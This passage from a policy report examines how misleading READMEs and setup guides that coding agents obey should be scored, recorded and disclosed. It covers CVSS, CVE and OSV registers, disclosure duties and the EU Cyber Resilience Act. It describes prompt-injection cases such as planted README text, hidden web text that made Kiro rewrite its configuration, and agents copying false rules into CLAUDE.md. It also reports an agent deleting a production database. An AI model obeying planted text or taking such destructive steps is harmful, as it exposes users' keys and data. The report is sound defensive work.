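Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate (0.85), $n$ is the number of runs (20), and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 64% to 95%, which is wide but good enough for a CNA that only needs to know whether the attack is real. Its lower end is also above the 50% that OpenAI requires for a bounty.

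Showing that a fix works takes many more runs. If an attack still succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, the highest success rate that is still plausible after $n$ runs with no success. After 20 such runs, the attack could still work about 14% of the time, and after 300, about 1%. An attack that works 5% of the time has about a 36% chance of going unnoticed in 20 runs, and if 1,000 agents then read a popular project's README, about 50 of them would obey it.

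The same bound applies to published experiments. An agent that refused a bad package in all ten of Bagmar and Saraf's runs might still install it up to 26% of the time. But chance cannot plausibly explain their largest differences between agents, where one refused every time and another installed the package every time.

These calculations account only for chance variation between runs. They assume that the runs are independent and that the model, harness and task stay the same, but a vendor's next update could change both the model and the harness.

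CNAs already accept flaws that attackers fail to exploit on most attempts. One is CVE-2024-6387, which the security company Qualys found in 2024 in OpenSSH, the software administrators use to log in to servers remotely. The attack works only if a timer interrupts the program at exactly the wrong moment. According to Qualys' *regreSSHion* (2024), hitting that moment took about 10,000 attempts on average, and getting full control of a current Debian server took six to eight hours.

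The comparison is only partly useful to a reporter. An attacker can keep retrying an attack on a server, but a planted line is tried again only when an agent next reads it. Qualys also traced the flaw to an October 2020 code change that accidentally removed a safeguard, and anyone can confirm this by reading the code, without exploiting the race condition. Nobody can find a corresponding line in a language model that explains why it follows a README's instructions one time in five.

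The objection is partly valid for records that attribute the problem to a model's behaviour. It barely applies to a guide whose instructions turn off a certificate check or name an unregistered package, because a CNA can confirm either problem by reading the guide and, for the package, looking up the name.

Amazon has shown how to record a vulnerability that depends on the model. CVE-2026-136267, which CIRCL lists and Amazon published on 25 November 2026, concerns Kiro Web, a hosted coding agent. The agent could repeat an attacker's crafted content back to the user, and because Kiro Web did not properly sanitize mixed data and markup, the attacker could then run commands in the user's development environment. Amazon describes this as exploitable "in combination with agents running specific models" and gives DeepSeek v3.2, GLM-5, MiniMax M2.1, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen3-coder-next as examples.

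Amazon filed the flaw against its own product and treated the choice of model as a condition for exploiting it. Readers can tell which set-ups were at risk without having to decide whether five other companies' models are defective. The record would be better with success rates, and its phrase "such as" leaves open whether other models were affected. But it shows that a CVE record can describe differences between models.

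### Scoring a setup guide

Severity scores raise a different difficulty, because CVSS assumes that the vulnerable thing is software, firmware or hardware. Suppose a setup guide tells readers to send a program's traffic through a relay at a domain the project never registered. An attacker registers the domain, then reads and alters whatever passes through. Using FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document*, published by the non-profit that owns CVSS, a scorer could reasonably answer as follows:

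- The attack vector is Network, since the attacker can be anywhere on the internet.
- The attack complexity is Low. Once the attacker owns the domain, the attack works on every reader who follows the guide.
- The attacker needs no privileges on the victim's machine.
- User interaction is Required, because somebody has to follow the guide. FIRST also counts a "user-initiated process", which describes an agent well.
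- The scope is Unchanged, meaning that the harm stays within what one security mechanism controls.
- The losses of confidentiality and integrity are High, and the loss of availability is None, because the traffic still gets through.

Each answer has a fixed number in the formula. The impact part is $6.42 \times [1 - (1-0.56)(1-0.56)(1-0)] = 5.18$. The exploitability part is $8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.62 = 2.84$. Added before rounding, they come to 8.01, which rounds up to 8.1 under the scoring rules, a High severity.

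If the guide instead turns off a certificate check, the attacker can read and alter the same traffic, but first has to get onto the network path between the user and the server. FIRST gives this as an example of High attack complexity, which lowers that value from 0.77 to 0.44 and the score to 6.8, or Medium. The lower score makes sense because the unregistered domain is easier to exploit, and it shows that CVSS can give different scores to different bad guides.

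Other answers are harder to settle, and they move the score a long way.

| Change to the unregistered-domain case | Score | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 | High |
| High attack complexity | 6.8 | Medium |
| Local attack vector | 7.1 | High |
| Local attack vector and High attack complexity | 6.3 | Medium |
| No user interaction, as when an outsider can trigger an unattended agent | 9.1 | Critical |
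| Changed scope | 9.3 | Critical |

The attack vector is uncertain because FIRST classifies tricking someone into opening a malicious document as Local, and a README in a downloaded folder is much like such a document. Two flaws in Amazon's Kiro products show how much this choice affects the score. *CVE-2026-5429* (2026), a listing by Croatia's computer emergency team, CERT.hr, describes a flaw in which a crafted colour theme name runs code when the user opens and trusts a project. That flaw has a Local vector and scores 7.8, while the Kiro Web flaw has a Network vector and scores 8.8 with all other metrics the same.

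Scope is even harder to score. The scorer has to decide whether the flaw harms resources outside the control of the vulnerable component's security mechanism, but a setup guide has none, so the question has no clear answer. A scorer who treats the guide as the vulnerable component and the user's machine as the victim could well choose Changed and arrive at 9.3.

An agent that obeys misleading documentation only sometimes makes attack complexity hard to choose too. In CVSS 3.1, Low means that an attacker can expect "repeatable success", while needing many attempts to win a race is a reason for High. Praetorian's *OpenSSH sshd Signal-Handler Race (“regreSSHion”)* accordingly gives OpenSSH's flaw High complexity and a score of 8.1. The boundary between Low and High has changed before. CERT/CC's *Attack Complexity* records that the first version of CVSS used High even for attacks that needed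 the victim to open an email.

Version 4.0 of FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) handles unreliable attacks better than the previous version. Attack complexity now covers only the defences an attacker must get around, not the number of attempts. A new metric, Attack Requirements, is set to Present when success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't fully control. An attack that an agent follows one time in five would fit under this metric.

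The new version also divides user interaction into Passive and Active. Asking an agent to set up a project is probably Passive, since the user does nothing unusual, while accepting a security warning is Active. The new version replaces scope with separate ratings for harm to the vulnerable system and harm to other systems. That removes one awkward question, but FIRST defines a system as a set of "computing logic", so a scorer still has to name the software that the guide describes, rather than the guide itself, as the vulnerable system.

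Moving to CVSS version 4.0 raises some scores and lowers others. The OpenSSH flaw's score rose to 9.2, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Kiro Web's fell from 8.8 to 7.5, with Attack Requirements marked Present, presumably because the attack needs particular models. Neither version has a field for the attack's success rate, so a scorer would have to state it in the description.

Disagreement over scores is a reason to publish the individual answers, as FIRST requires, and to treat the score with caution, but it is a weak reason to refuse a record. The CVE rules don't require a score, and scorers disagreed about Tomcat's documentation error too.

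### Too many reports

The CVE Program had a volume problem before anyone proposed that it cover documentation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), an average of 174 new records a day appeared in early 2026, up from 132 a year before. Jerry Gamblin, then at Cisco, expected about 70,000 for 2026, compared with 48,171 in 2025. By early December, CIRCL had counted 10,299 records in 180 days for VulnCheck, a single CNA.

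The CVE Program held a forum on AI-enabled discovery on 30 July 2026, and more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. In a live poll, participants reported that their workloads had risen sharply and that automation had provided only limited relief. Open-source maintainers were among those who had benefited least. Some participants wrote that they now received at least ten times as many reports as before. They complained of duplicates, false positives, ordinary bugs presented as vulnerabilities, and reports that demonstrated no effect on security. Obviously nonsensical reports were becoming rarer, but wrong reports now looked professional and took longer to reject.

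The organisers treated the poll as a trial run, and people who are struggling have more reason to attend such an event. Still, the complaints closely match what a flood of documentation reports would look like. A language model can find an ambiguous sentence in almost any manual, write two pages confidently describing the danger and propose a severity score. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA told the forum that models tend to inflate severity when asked for a number, and do better when they answer each CVSS question separately.

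Although Gamblin had earlier complained about "CVE stuffing", he argued that CVE exists to name vulnerabilities and that a longer list is not a crisis when only a small fraction of the entries need urgent action. People who use the list can filter it, but that helps CNAs less, because someone has to examine each report before it gets a name. The forum's notes describe this sorting as the main bottleneck.

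Chris Nims of Capital One pointed out that engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than fixing it would take. This is even more true of documentation, where the fix may be a few words.

The CVE Program has also written screening rules that would suit documentation, though for another purpose. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial in which leading AI companies could assign IDs to flaws that their models find in other people's products. Participants must supply reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding and check for duplicates. They may not assign an ID when the supplier is itself a CNA. When no CNA covers the supplier, they must contact the supplier and wait 72 hours, in case it prefers to get an ID elsewhere.

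Under the trial's most useful rule, participants "do not assign" when nothing technical stops a user from installing a product in a way that exposes the flaw, but the supplier doesn't support that installation or it "lacks meaningful real-world security relevance". The program also suggests asking the model whether a vulnerable environment is "guaranteed or even likely".

The rule binds only the companies in the trial, but any CNA could ask the same question about a README. A guide that tells users to turn off a certificate check passes easily, since following the official guide is the supported way to install the product. The instruction "Start with an empty database" may fail, because it causes harm only where an agent running tests can also delete customer records, and the reporter would have to show that this setup is common.

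Most kinds of misleading documentation are naturally limited, because there are only so many hostile projects, planted edits, dangerous commands and unregistered names, and a corrected line stays correct until somebody changes it. Agent-only misreadings have no such limit if CNAs count them by sentence. If just one in a thousand of the two million READMEs that Nakibly and Babo searched contained a sentence that some agent might misread, there would be 2,000 candidates. Testing each candidate 20 times on each of nine combinations of harness and model would take 360,000 runs, and each new model would require more.

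Counting flaws by agent makes the number of cases manageable. There are only dozens of widely used coding agents, and an agent that deletes databases without checking which one it has opened has one flaw, no matter how many guides can trigger it. A CNA that accepted misreadings only as evidence of a flaw in an agent would therefore receive few distinct cases, and it could close duplicates by pointing to the existing record.

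### What anyone could do with the record

When a vulnerability scanner finds software with a known flaw, an administrator upgrades, removes or reconfigures it. Vulnerability records filed against agents fit this routine well. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) describes how crafted instructions could make the desktop version of Kiro write to files such as `.vscode/tasks.json`, which can run commands as soon as someone opens the folder. A scanner can find copies older than version 0.11, and the administrator can upgrade them.

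Customers have less to do in response to the Kiro Web record, because Amazon had already fixed the hosted service and told them they did not need to act. A cautious subscriber could still use the record's dates, 18 May to 30 October 2026, to decide which sessions to check for signs of intrusion.

Aviatrix, a cloud security company, reports that researchers exploited another Kiro flaw in July 2026. They used hidden text on a web page to make Kiro rewrite its own configuration and run an attacker's code. AWS fixed the problem, but Aviatrix found no CVE ID for it, so an administrator who relies on a scanner would get no warning about unpatched copies.

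Records against documentation fit the routine less well, because a scanner that matches only version numbers cannot detect whether anyone followed the guide. Upgrading installs a corrected guide but leaves the certificate check switched off, so the administrator needs to know which setting the guide changed and how to change it back. If the record quoted the exact configuration line, a scanner could search for that line and find only the machines where someone followed the bad advice.

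### Registers for hostile packages

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) already maintains a better tool than CVE for hostile software. It is a public collection of reports on malicious packages, written in the format used by OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities. OpenSSF explains that package registries often delete a hostile package without leaving a public record, so people who have already installed it may never find out.

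A typical entry, OSV's *Malicious code in openai-agents-helpers (npm)* (MAL-2026-6582), describes a package whose installation script collects the user's code-hosting login, cloud account settings and email addresses. A scanner can match such an entry to an installed package by name. OpenSSF's *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* tested this with a harmless package called `reuests`, a misspelling of the popular `requests`, and a short script that compared the list of installed packages with the database.

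GitHub now imports these reports for eight package registries and can alert projects that depend on a listed package if their owners have turned alerts on. According to GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm*, it publishes malware advisories without having a person read each one first, because a package may be stealing passwords in the meantime. People do review its vulnerability advisories, where the affected versions and severity need checking. GitHub can skip this review for malware because the only question is nearly always whether the package is hostile. It also stops any unexpectedly large import and can withdraw a bad batch all at once.

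Wrong instructions would need the slower, reviewed route, since somebody has to judge the text. But the faster route could handle much of the reporting for references that an attacker could claim. If an attacker had registered `react-codeshift`, a single malicious-package entry could have warned every project that installed it, regardless of which repository had pointed to it, while CVE might have needed hundreds of records.

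That advantage begins only after an attacker has acted, because an unregistered name has no package to list. The collection covers packages, so it would not include a lapsed domain or an abandoned account. It also does not cover a hostile README in a repository that nobody has published as a package, though GitHub's abuse team can take such a repository down.

### Registers for incidents and model behaviour

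An incident register doesn't require anyone to decide which product was at fault. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, describes an agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, that misinterpreted a routine task and destroyed a rental platform's data, causing a 30-hour outage. The case resembles the emptied customer database, but the OECD's summary does not attribute the mistake to any documentation, so the case counts as an incident and not yet as an agent-only misreading.

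The AI Incident Database likewise accepts reports of alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated, without ruling on every factual claim. It uses a separate term, "AI issue", for harm that has not yet happened or been detected. A collection of such cases could show that agents keep making the same mistake, but an administrator cannot use it to determine what to upgrade.

AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, comes closest to recording how often a model fails. It sorts reports by how strong their quantitative evidence is, from an "Issue", based on a handful of samples, to a "Detection", where a measured rate crosses a critical threshold. In one AVID report, the model Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 passed 5 of 7 trials of a test for hostile web code. A pass rate is the right form of evidence, but seven trials are far too few, since the Wilson interval runs from about 36% to 92%. AVID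 still uses a working definition of "AI vulnerability", and its current release includes reports but no new vulnerability records. For now it suits researchers better than administrators.

An ordinary documentation bug report is the simplest of these records and often the most effective. It goes to the person who can change the misleading sentence, and it requires no scoring or agreement about what a vulnerability is. But it helps only those who read the documentation after the change.

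The best register for each kind therefore depends on who still has something to do.

| Kind | Where to record it | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile project | OSV's malicious-package records if it is a package, otherwise an abuse report to the host | Scanners find the package, and users remove it and replace their keys. The host takes the repository down. |
| Planted text | A CVE record for the project, with dates, if agents may already have obeyed it. A separate one for any agent whose harness let the action through. | Users who ran an agent between those dates replace their keys. Administrators upgrade the agent. |
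| Wrong instruction | A documentation bug, plus a CVE record that identifies the unsafe setting | The maintainer corrects the guide, and administrators find and reverse the change. |
| Claimable reference | A documentation bug and, if people already rely on the name, a CVE record. A malicious-package record once an attacker publishes a package under it. | The maintainer registers or removes the name. If an attacker got there first, scanners look for the package. |
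| Agent-only misreading | A documentation bug, and an AI incident database if it did harm. A CVE record only for an agent with an identifiable flaw. | The maintainer clarifies the sentence, and the vendor adds the missing check. |

Larkmail would need several records. A malicious-package record for `larkmail-init` would help scanners find it, and a CVE record for the agent would prompt administrators to upgrade. Both could miss a developer who lost the keys by typing the command by hand, because that developer didn't run it through the agent, and `npx` can run a package without adding it to the project's dependency list, where many scanners look. The CVE record for Larkmail's guide may be the only warning that applies to that developer.

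## What maintainers and agent vendors should disclose, and to whom

The developer who typed Larkmail's install command by hand will hear about the theft only if somebody publishes a warning. Larkmail's maintainer, the npm registry and the agent vendor could each leave that to the others. Existing norms for disclosing software flaws cover part of the problem. The rest depends on proposals, some from people who handle vulnerability reports and some that extend the existing norms to text. Any recommendation below that is not attributed to a named body is an inference from those norms, not an existing rule.

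### Norms that already exist

ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard on vulnerability disclosure, tells vendors how to receive reports and publish advisories. CERT/CC's guide to coordinated disclosure also covers researchers and the coordinators who work between them and vendors. Both documents bind only those who adopt them, and a volunteer who maintains a library at weekends has probably adopted neither.

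The CVE Program has binding rules for its CNAs. Each CNA must publish guidance on how it assigns CVE IDs during disclosure, and a supplier that acts as a CNA must publish its advisories where people can read them without logging in. A CNA considering an ID for somebody else's product should make a good-faith effort to notify the supplier. It should also consult others when a decision requires unusual judgment, as a first case about a README surely would.

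A CNA of last resort, such as MITRE, may skip notifying suppliers that aren't CNAs to save effort. Most volunteer projects aren't CNAs, so a maintainer could learn from a stranger that the project's README has a CVE record. Anyone who requests a CVE ID from MITRE should therefore also write to the maintainer.

Another CVE rule requires a CNA to offer some way to request an ID without terms that restrict assigning the ID and publishing the record. If it offers none, it effectively gives up its right of first refusal, and the reporter may ask another CNA. An agent vendor that accepts reports only through a bounty platform, under terms that forbid publication, could therefore lose control of the record. The rule has some practical use, since three vendors paid Aonan Guan for prompt injection reports and published nothing.

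According to the CVE Program's notes on the July 2026 forum on AI-enabled discovery, Christopher Robinson of the Linux Foundation asked people who send reports to include a proof of concept, tests and a proposed patch where possible. Stig Palmquist, another panellist, wanted only the detail a maintainer needs to understand and reproduce the problem. Both requests are easier to meet for documentation than for code, since the patch may be one reworded sentence.

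### Who should get the report

A report should go first to whoever can remove the cause, and that differs among the five kinds.

Reports about a hostile project should go to the package registry or the site that hosts the repository. The project's author is the attacker, so a private report would only give them time to move elsewhere. If an agent skipped an approval while following the project's instructions, the agent's vendor should get a separate report, because another hostile project could exploit the same gap.

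Whoever finds planted text should report it to the maintainer, the host and the agent vendor on the same day, because each can respond differently. The maintainer can delete the text. The host can suspend the account that proposed it and search other repositories for the same wording. The agent vendor can fix whatever weakness let the agent act on it. If the edit came from the maintainer's own account, the host should be told first, because an attacker may be reading the maintainer's messages.

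Only the maintainer can correct a wrong instruction at its source. An agent vendor that receives a report may warn its users, but the documentation will go on misleading everyone else. The owners of translations and copies on other sites will need the same report.

With a claimable reference, the order of steps matters more than who receives the report. If nobody has registered the name, someone should register it *before* anyone edits the guide. Otherwise, the edit would reveal the unclaimed name to anyone watching the repository, while old copies of the guide would still send readers to it. The maintainer is the best person to register the name, but if they don't answer, the reporter can publish an empty package under it, as Eriksen did with `react-codeshift`, and hand it over later. If an attacker already has the name, the reporter should notify the registry first.

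If only agents misread a passage, the reporter should send the finding and the log to the agent vendor. The maintainer should get an ordinary public issue suggesting clearer wording. If several vendors' agents misread the same sentence, the maintainer's edit may still be the quickest protection, because it doesn't depend on several companies shipping a release.

Some projects have no active maintainer. Daniel Larson of CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, told the forum that AI tools now find flaws in abandoned projects where it is unclear who should assign an ID. The host can mark such a repository as archived, but agents can still read its README, so a public record may be the only correction anyone makes.

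### What the report should contain

CERT/CC's *Basic Vulnerability Advisory Document*, a template for advisories, is a reasonable starting point. It has fields for the product and version, the type of flaw, how an attacker could exploit it, what the attacker gains, and the fix or a workaround. It also includes the full set of CVSS metric values, not just the score, and the dates of the first attempt to contact the vendor, the vendor's response, the patch and the disclosure.

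The template has no fields for the details that decide a documentation case, so a reporter should add these:

| Detail | Why the recipient needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact text, its file and its revision | The maintainer may have edited the page since. The quotation should come from the raw file, which includes hidden comments. |
| Where the agent got the text | The repository, the package registry and a documentation service may each hold a different copy. |
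| The agent, its version, the model and the date | The same model can behave differently in another vendor's harness. |
| The user's request | "Install this" and "follow every step in the README" give the text different amounts of authority. |
| Permissions in force | A sandbox, blocked network access or an earlier approval can decide whether any harm follows. |
| Number of trials and number of successes | A single log proves that the problem can happen. Only a count that includes the failures indicates how often. |
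| The harm shown | "The agent sent a file of fake keys to a server I control" is evidence. "The agent could leak keys" is a guess. |
| Whether a competent developer would take the same step | If so, the maintainer probably has something to fix. If not, the vendor probably does. |

For the last item, a reporter who can get two or three colleagues to try the task should include the colleagues' results. Otherwise, a sentence of reasoning is enough if the reporter presents it as judgment.

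Pasting a planted instruction into a public bug report may trigger it again, because many projects now let an agent read incoming issues. The prose attack on Gemini CLI began with text in a GitHub issue. It is safer to send the report to the project's private security contact, put the exact text in an attached file, and warn at the top of the report that the file contains instructions an agent might follow.

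Published advisories carry the same risk, because readers' agents will read them too. An advisory can usually describe the trace a bad step leaves without reprinting the command. For example, npm stops checking certificates when its settings file contains `strict-ssl=false`. An advisory can tell people to search for that line, by hand or with a scanner, and leave out the command that writes it.

Reports should also be short. Palmquist complained that the length of AI-generated submissions makes real findings harder to assess. Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, described MINT, a triage tool in development that first checks whether the files and functions mentioned in a report exist in the project. If a documentation report gave a file name and revision, this check would show within seconds whether the file exists.

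### Why correcting the text ends the embargo

The CVE Program describes an embargo as a period in which a flaw stays out of public view while the supplier develops a fix or mitigation. Programmers can prepare a code fix in private and release it together with an advisory. A maintainer can also draft a documentation fix in private, but it protects nobody until it is public. The repository's history then shows the old sentence beside the new one, with the date. An attacker can find the misleading text just by reading that change, while working out a flaw from a code patch may take some skill.

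Publishing the correction therefore ends the embargo on the text, whatever the parties have agreed. The maintainer should prepare the advisory before correcting the text and publish both together. Otherwise attackers will learn about the problem from the edit history while users who followed the old text get no warning.

A maintainer also shouldn't leave planted text in place while an agent vendor works on a fix. The text has been public since it appeared, so leaving it up hides nothing from the attacker who wrote it and exposes more readers. This gives the vendor less time than it would get for an ordinary code flaw. The vendor may reasonably object, since attackers could try the deleted line on its customers. But that doesn't justify a longer embargo when the maintainer's readers are already losing files.

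The agent's own flaw can often stay private for longer than the documentation error. Correcting Larkmail's guide reveals the name of the bad package but not that the harness checks only the first word of a command, so the reporter can keep quiet about the harness until the vendor has fixed it.

Rewriting the repository's history to remove the bad line is a mistake, because other people's copies will still contain it and users need the true dates to find out whether they were exposed.

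### When a maintainer owes an advisory

The CVE rules recommend disclosure when people other than the supplier need to act or assess their risk. Maintainers can apply the same idea by asking whether anyone who followed the old documentation still needs to act after the text is corrected.

If not, a quiet correction with an honest commit message is enough. That covers an ambiguous sentence that has done no known harm. It also covers an unregistered package name if the maintainer has since claimed it and nobody else ever published anything under it, because the command would have failed until the maintainer claimed the name.

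Users need an advisory if they still have to act after the documentation is corrected. If they followed a guide that turned off a certificate check, the check stays off on their systems even after the guide is fixed. An attacker who held a package name for even a day may have collected keys that still work. If a guide only lists an outdated version of a library, the maintainer can correct it and link to the library's existing CVE record.

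Maintainers will seldom know whether anybody ran the bad step. They could fairly worry about alarming thousands of people when no one was affected, and Ayala pointed out that CVE procedures designed for companies with security teams are hard on volunteers. But a four-sentence notice can achieve most of what a formal advisory does. When the possible harm is stolen keys, silence could hurt a reader far more than a false alarm, which would take up only a few minutes of each reader's time.

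#### Dates and versions

A useful notice must include the dates or versions in which the text was wrong. Maintainers can identify documentation shipped with a release by the release's version number. A documentation website should show when each page last changed and keep the earlier wording available. In a Git repository, `git log -S` followed by a phrase lists the commits that added or removed that phrase, so a maintainer can usually find when the wrong text was added and removed in a minute.

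Correcting the documentation in the repository may not correct every copy. The README on a package's npm page comes from the published package, so the old text stays there until the maintainer publishes a new version. Services such as Context Hub also keep their own copies. A careful maintainer gives the affected dates for the repository and the affected version numbers for the package, and the CVE rules allow a record to include both.

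#### Warning people who already acted

The first place to post the notice is the page that contained the bad text, because returning readers and their agents will see it there. Release notes reach people who upgrade, and a CVE record reaches administrators who rely on scanners. Apache's 2022 CVE record about Tomcat's documentation is a good model for the wording.

People also need to know how to undo the step. In Shmueli's tests, some agents copied a false requirement from a guide into the project's CLAUDE.md file, where it would have remained even after the guide was corrected or removed. The notice should therefore include an instruction to search standing guidance files for the old wording, which an ordinary software advisory wouldn't need.

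#### Stating what is in scope

Many projects have a `SECURITY.md` file that explains how to report flaws, and few readers could guess from one whether a bad sentence counts. Deana O'Meara of NVIDIA told the forum that these files also give AI tools context that improves the findings they generate. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's published criteria show how specific such a policy can be. A policy for documentation might read:

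> Our README, `docs` folder and documentation website are in scope. Please report privately any text added without our knowledge, any instruction that leaves readers less secure without a warning, and any package, domain or account name that we do not control. If an AI agent misread a sentence that people understand, please open an ordinary issue. Tutorials and translations on other sites are out of scope.

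With this, researchers would know where to write, and a CNA would have some evidence of what the project promises its readers. A CNA could still assign a CVE ID for something the project excludes.

### What agent vendors should publish

Vendors already disclose much of what follows, but they spread it across manuals, bounty terms and replies to journalists and researchers. Five practices would help maintainers and reporters most.

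**A vendor should list the sources its agent reads and say how much authority each one has.** These sources include the user's message, standing guidance files, READMEs, web pages and tool output. The vendor should also describe the safeguards that apply before the agent acts on text from each source. Some of this is already public. OpenAI's description of Codex explains the order of priority among roles, and Anthropic explains that the contents of CLAUDE.md arrive as a user message. GitHub lists injection through content that users chose to give an AI tool as a risk it accepts. But Wiz learned only after reporting GhostApproval that Anthropic considered the attack outside its threat model. Attackers can already find out what an agent obeys by testing it on their own machines, so the fear of helping them is a weak reason to withhold the list from users, who mostly can't run such tests.

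**Vendors should accept reports of attacks that start with third-party text.** OpenAI, Google and GitHub already do, but Anthropic's terms do not mention such text. A vendor can accept a report without paying for it. Google disappointed researchers by ruling out rewards in its list of known issues in Antigravity, but it at least told users that injected instructions could be used to steal their data.

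**Vendors should say whether a fix is in the model or the harness.** A harness fix has a version number that an administrator can check, and it usually works however the attacker rewords the text. Retraining a model only lowers the attack's success rate, and the improvement may vanish when the user picks a different model. Anthropic's record for the huggingface.co flaw identifies the website approval as the fault, so readers can tell what changed. OpenAI's policy excludes model behaviour, so a fix made by retraining might never appear in a record. A vendor could instead publish the attack's success rate before and after retraining, with the number of trials.

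**Vendors should test again when the model changes.** They can keep every reported text, with the reporter's set-up, and run it against each new combination of model and harness before release. A few runs in which the attack fails are weak evidence that it no longer works, so vendors should publish the number of runs with the result. Amazon's record for Kiro Web comes closest to this because it names models with which the attack worked. Anthropic commissioned repeated tests from Trajectory Labs, but those used a browser integration rather than setup guides.

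An agent vendor that learns of a planted line in a README should tell the maintainer. The vendor may be the first to know, because a customer has reported the line or a classifier keeps blocking the same command. The CVE Program requires a supplier CNA that finds a flaw in a dependency it uses to notify the upstream supplier, if the upstream supplier is also a CNA. That rule does not apply to a README that a customer's agent happened to open, because the README is not the vendor's dependency, so the maintainer may hear nothing.

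A drawback of this fifth practice is that a vendor would be passing on something it learned from a customer's session. The vendor could limit the practice to text in public repositories and send only the text, the file and the revision. A customer might still object, so the vendor should explain the practice in its privacy terms before starting it.

### When European law compels a report

Apart from the CNAs' duties, all of this is voluntary, but the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is binding. It applies to hardware and software that companies supply on the EU market in the course of commercial activity, even free of charge. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities through a portal launched by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*).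 Most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

The Act requires a report when attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in the product, or when a severe incident affects the product's security. How either condition applies to misleading documentation has to be inferred from the Act's wording. The European Commission's July 2026 guidance on the Act is not binding, but Jones Day expects the authorities to use it to interpret the Act consistently (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

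#### Whether a bad guide is a vulnerability under the Act

The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. It defines software as the part of an electronic information system that consists of computer code, and a sentence in a README is not code. The Act also excludes websites that do not support a product's functionality, so it probably does not cover most documentation sites.

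An install command is a closer case. BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software* interprets the definition of software as covering any code that lets someone give orders to a computer. On that reading, a command in a setup guide might count. But the definition also requires the code to be part of a system, and the command is not part of one until somebody runs it.

From December 2027, a manufacturer can break the Act by publishing a bad guide, even if the guide does not count as a vulnerability. The Act will require instructions that "allow for the secure installation, operation and use" of the product. A guide that tells users to turn off a certificate check without explaining the danger would seem to fail that requirement.

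Manufacturers will also have to warn users about circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable misuse, that could create significant risks. The Act defines such misuse to include misuse resulting from "interaction with other systems". A coding agent that reads the manual is arguably one of those systems. If so, a manufacturer that knows agents misread its manual may have to warn users about it, which no CVE rule would require.

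#### Whether an agent's weakness counts

Agent vendors fit the Act much more easily. A coding agent is software, and "susceptibility" describes an agent's tendency to obey planted text fairly well. The Act also counts remote processing as part of the product if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer designed the processing software or is responsible for it. A vendor's own hosted model would probably qualify. OpenAI generally does not assign CVE IDs for problems on its own servers, but that policy would not exempt it from any reporting duty under the Act. If an agent runs another company's model, it is less clear whether the model counts as part of the product, but the agent's harness would still be a product.

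The duty to report a vulnerability arises only once there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it against a system without the owner's consent. A researcher's tests on their own machine do not count, however many succeed. Most of the experiments with planted READMEs would therefore not have triggered the duty, nor would an honest mistake in a guide that no attacker has used.

A severe incident does not have to involve an attacker. The manufacturer must say in its first notice whether it suspects a malicious act, which implies that accidents can count. An incident is severe if it affects, or could affect, the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it could lead to malicious code running on a user's systems. An agent that empties a customer database because it misread a test guide may meet the first condition. The vendor would answer that its product was never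 supposed to protect that database, and whether that argument holds is unsettled. The kind of case least likely to get a CVE ID might therefore still require a report to the authorities.

#### Deadlines

After becoming aware of the exploitation or incident, the manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. For a vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available. For a severe incident, it is due one month after the fuller notification.

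The manufacturer files once, with the national incident response team for its main EU establishment, and ENISA normally receives the notification at the same time. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the form's fields, and at 24 hours the manufacturer has to supply little more than its name, the product, the type of event and a title. The CVE ID is optional, so a vendor cannot delay filing until a CNA decides whether a misleading README deserves one.

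The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the problem and anything they can do to protect themselves. If the manufacturer is slow, the response team may tell them instead. Paying a researcher and publishing nothing, as vendors did with Guan's reports, would break this rule if attackers had been using the flaw.

#### Open-source projects

Volunteer maintainers are mostly outside the Act. The EU does not treat unmonetised open-source software as a commercial activity, even if its makers accept donations, as long as they do not intend to make a profit. ORC WG's *Open source projects* (2025), a draft FAQ from a working group on regulation and open source, puts individuals who do not monetise their projects out of scope, so Larkmail's maintainer would have no obligations to the authorities.

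Foundations and similar organisations may be "open-source software stewards", which have lighter duties. A steward is an organisation that gives sustained support to open-source products meant for commercial use. It must report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it is involved in developing the product, and severe incidents only if they affect the systems it provides for development.

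That last condition would treat similar cases of planted text differently. An attacker who breaks into a foundation's code-hosting server to change a README has affected the foundation's systems. If a stranger proposes the same change and a maintainer accepts it, the systems have worked normally, so the duty may not arise even though readers face the same danger.

The stewards' duties begin on 11 December 2027, the date that Markovic also gives. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) mentions their reporting duty beside the manufacturers' date of September 2026, but the Act's application clause, which Prighter reproduces, brings forward only the article on manufacturers' reports and a chapter on assessment bodies. The stewards' duties are in a different article. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page is consistent with the later date, as it describes the platform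 as serving stewards "once applicable". Stewards face no fines for breaking the Act, and small companies face none for missing the 24-hour deadline.

#### Voluntary reports

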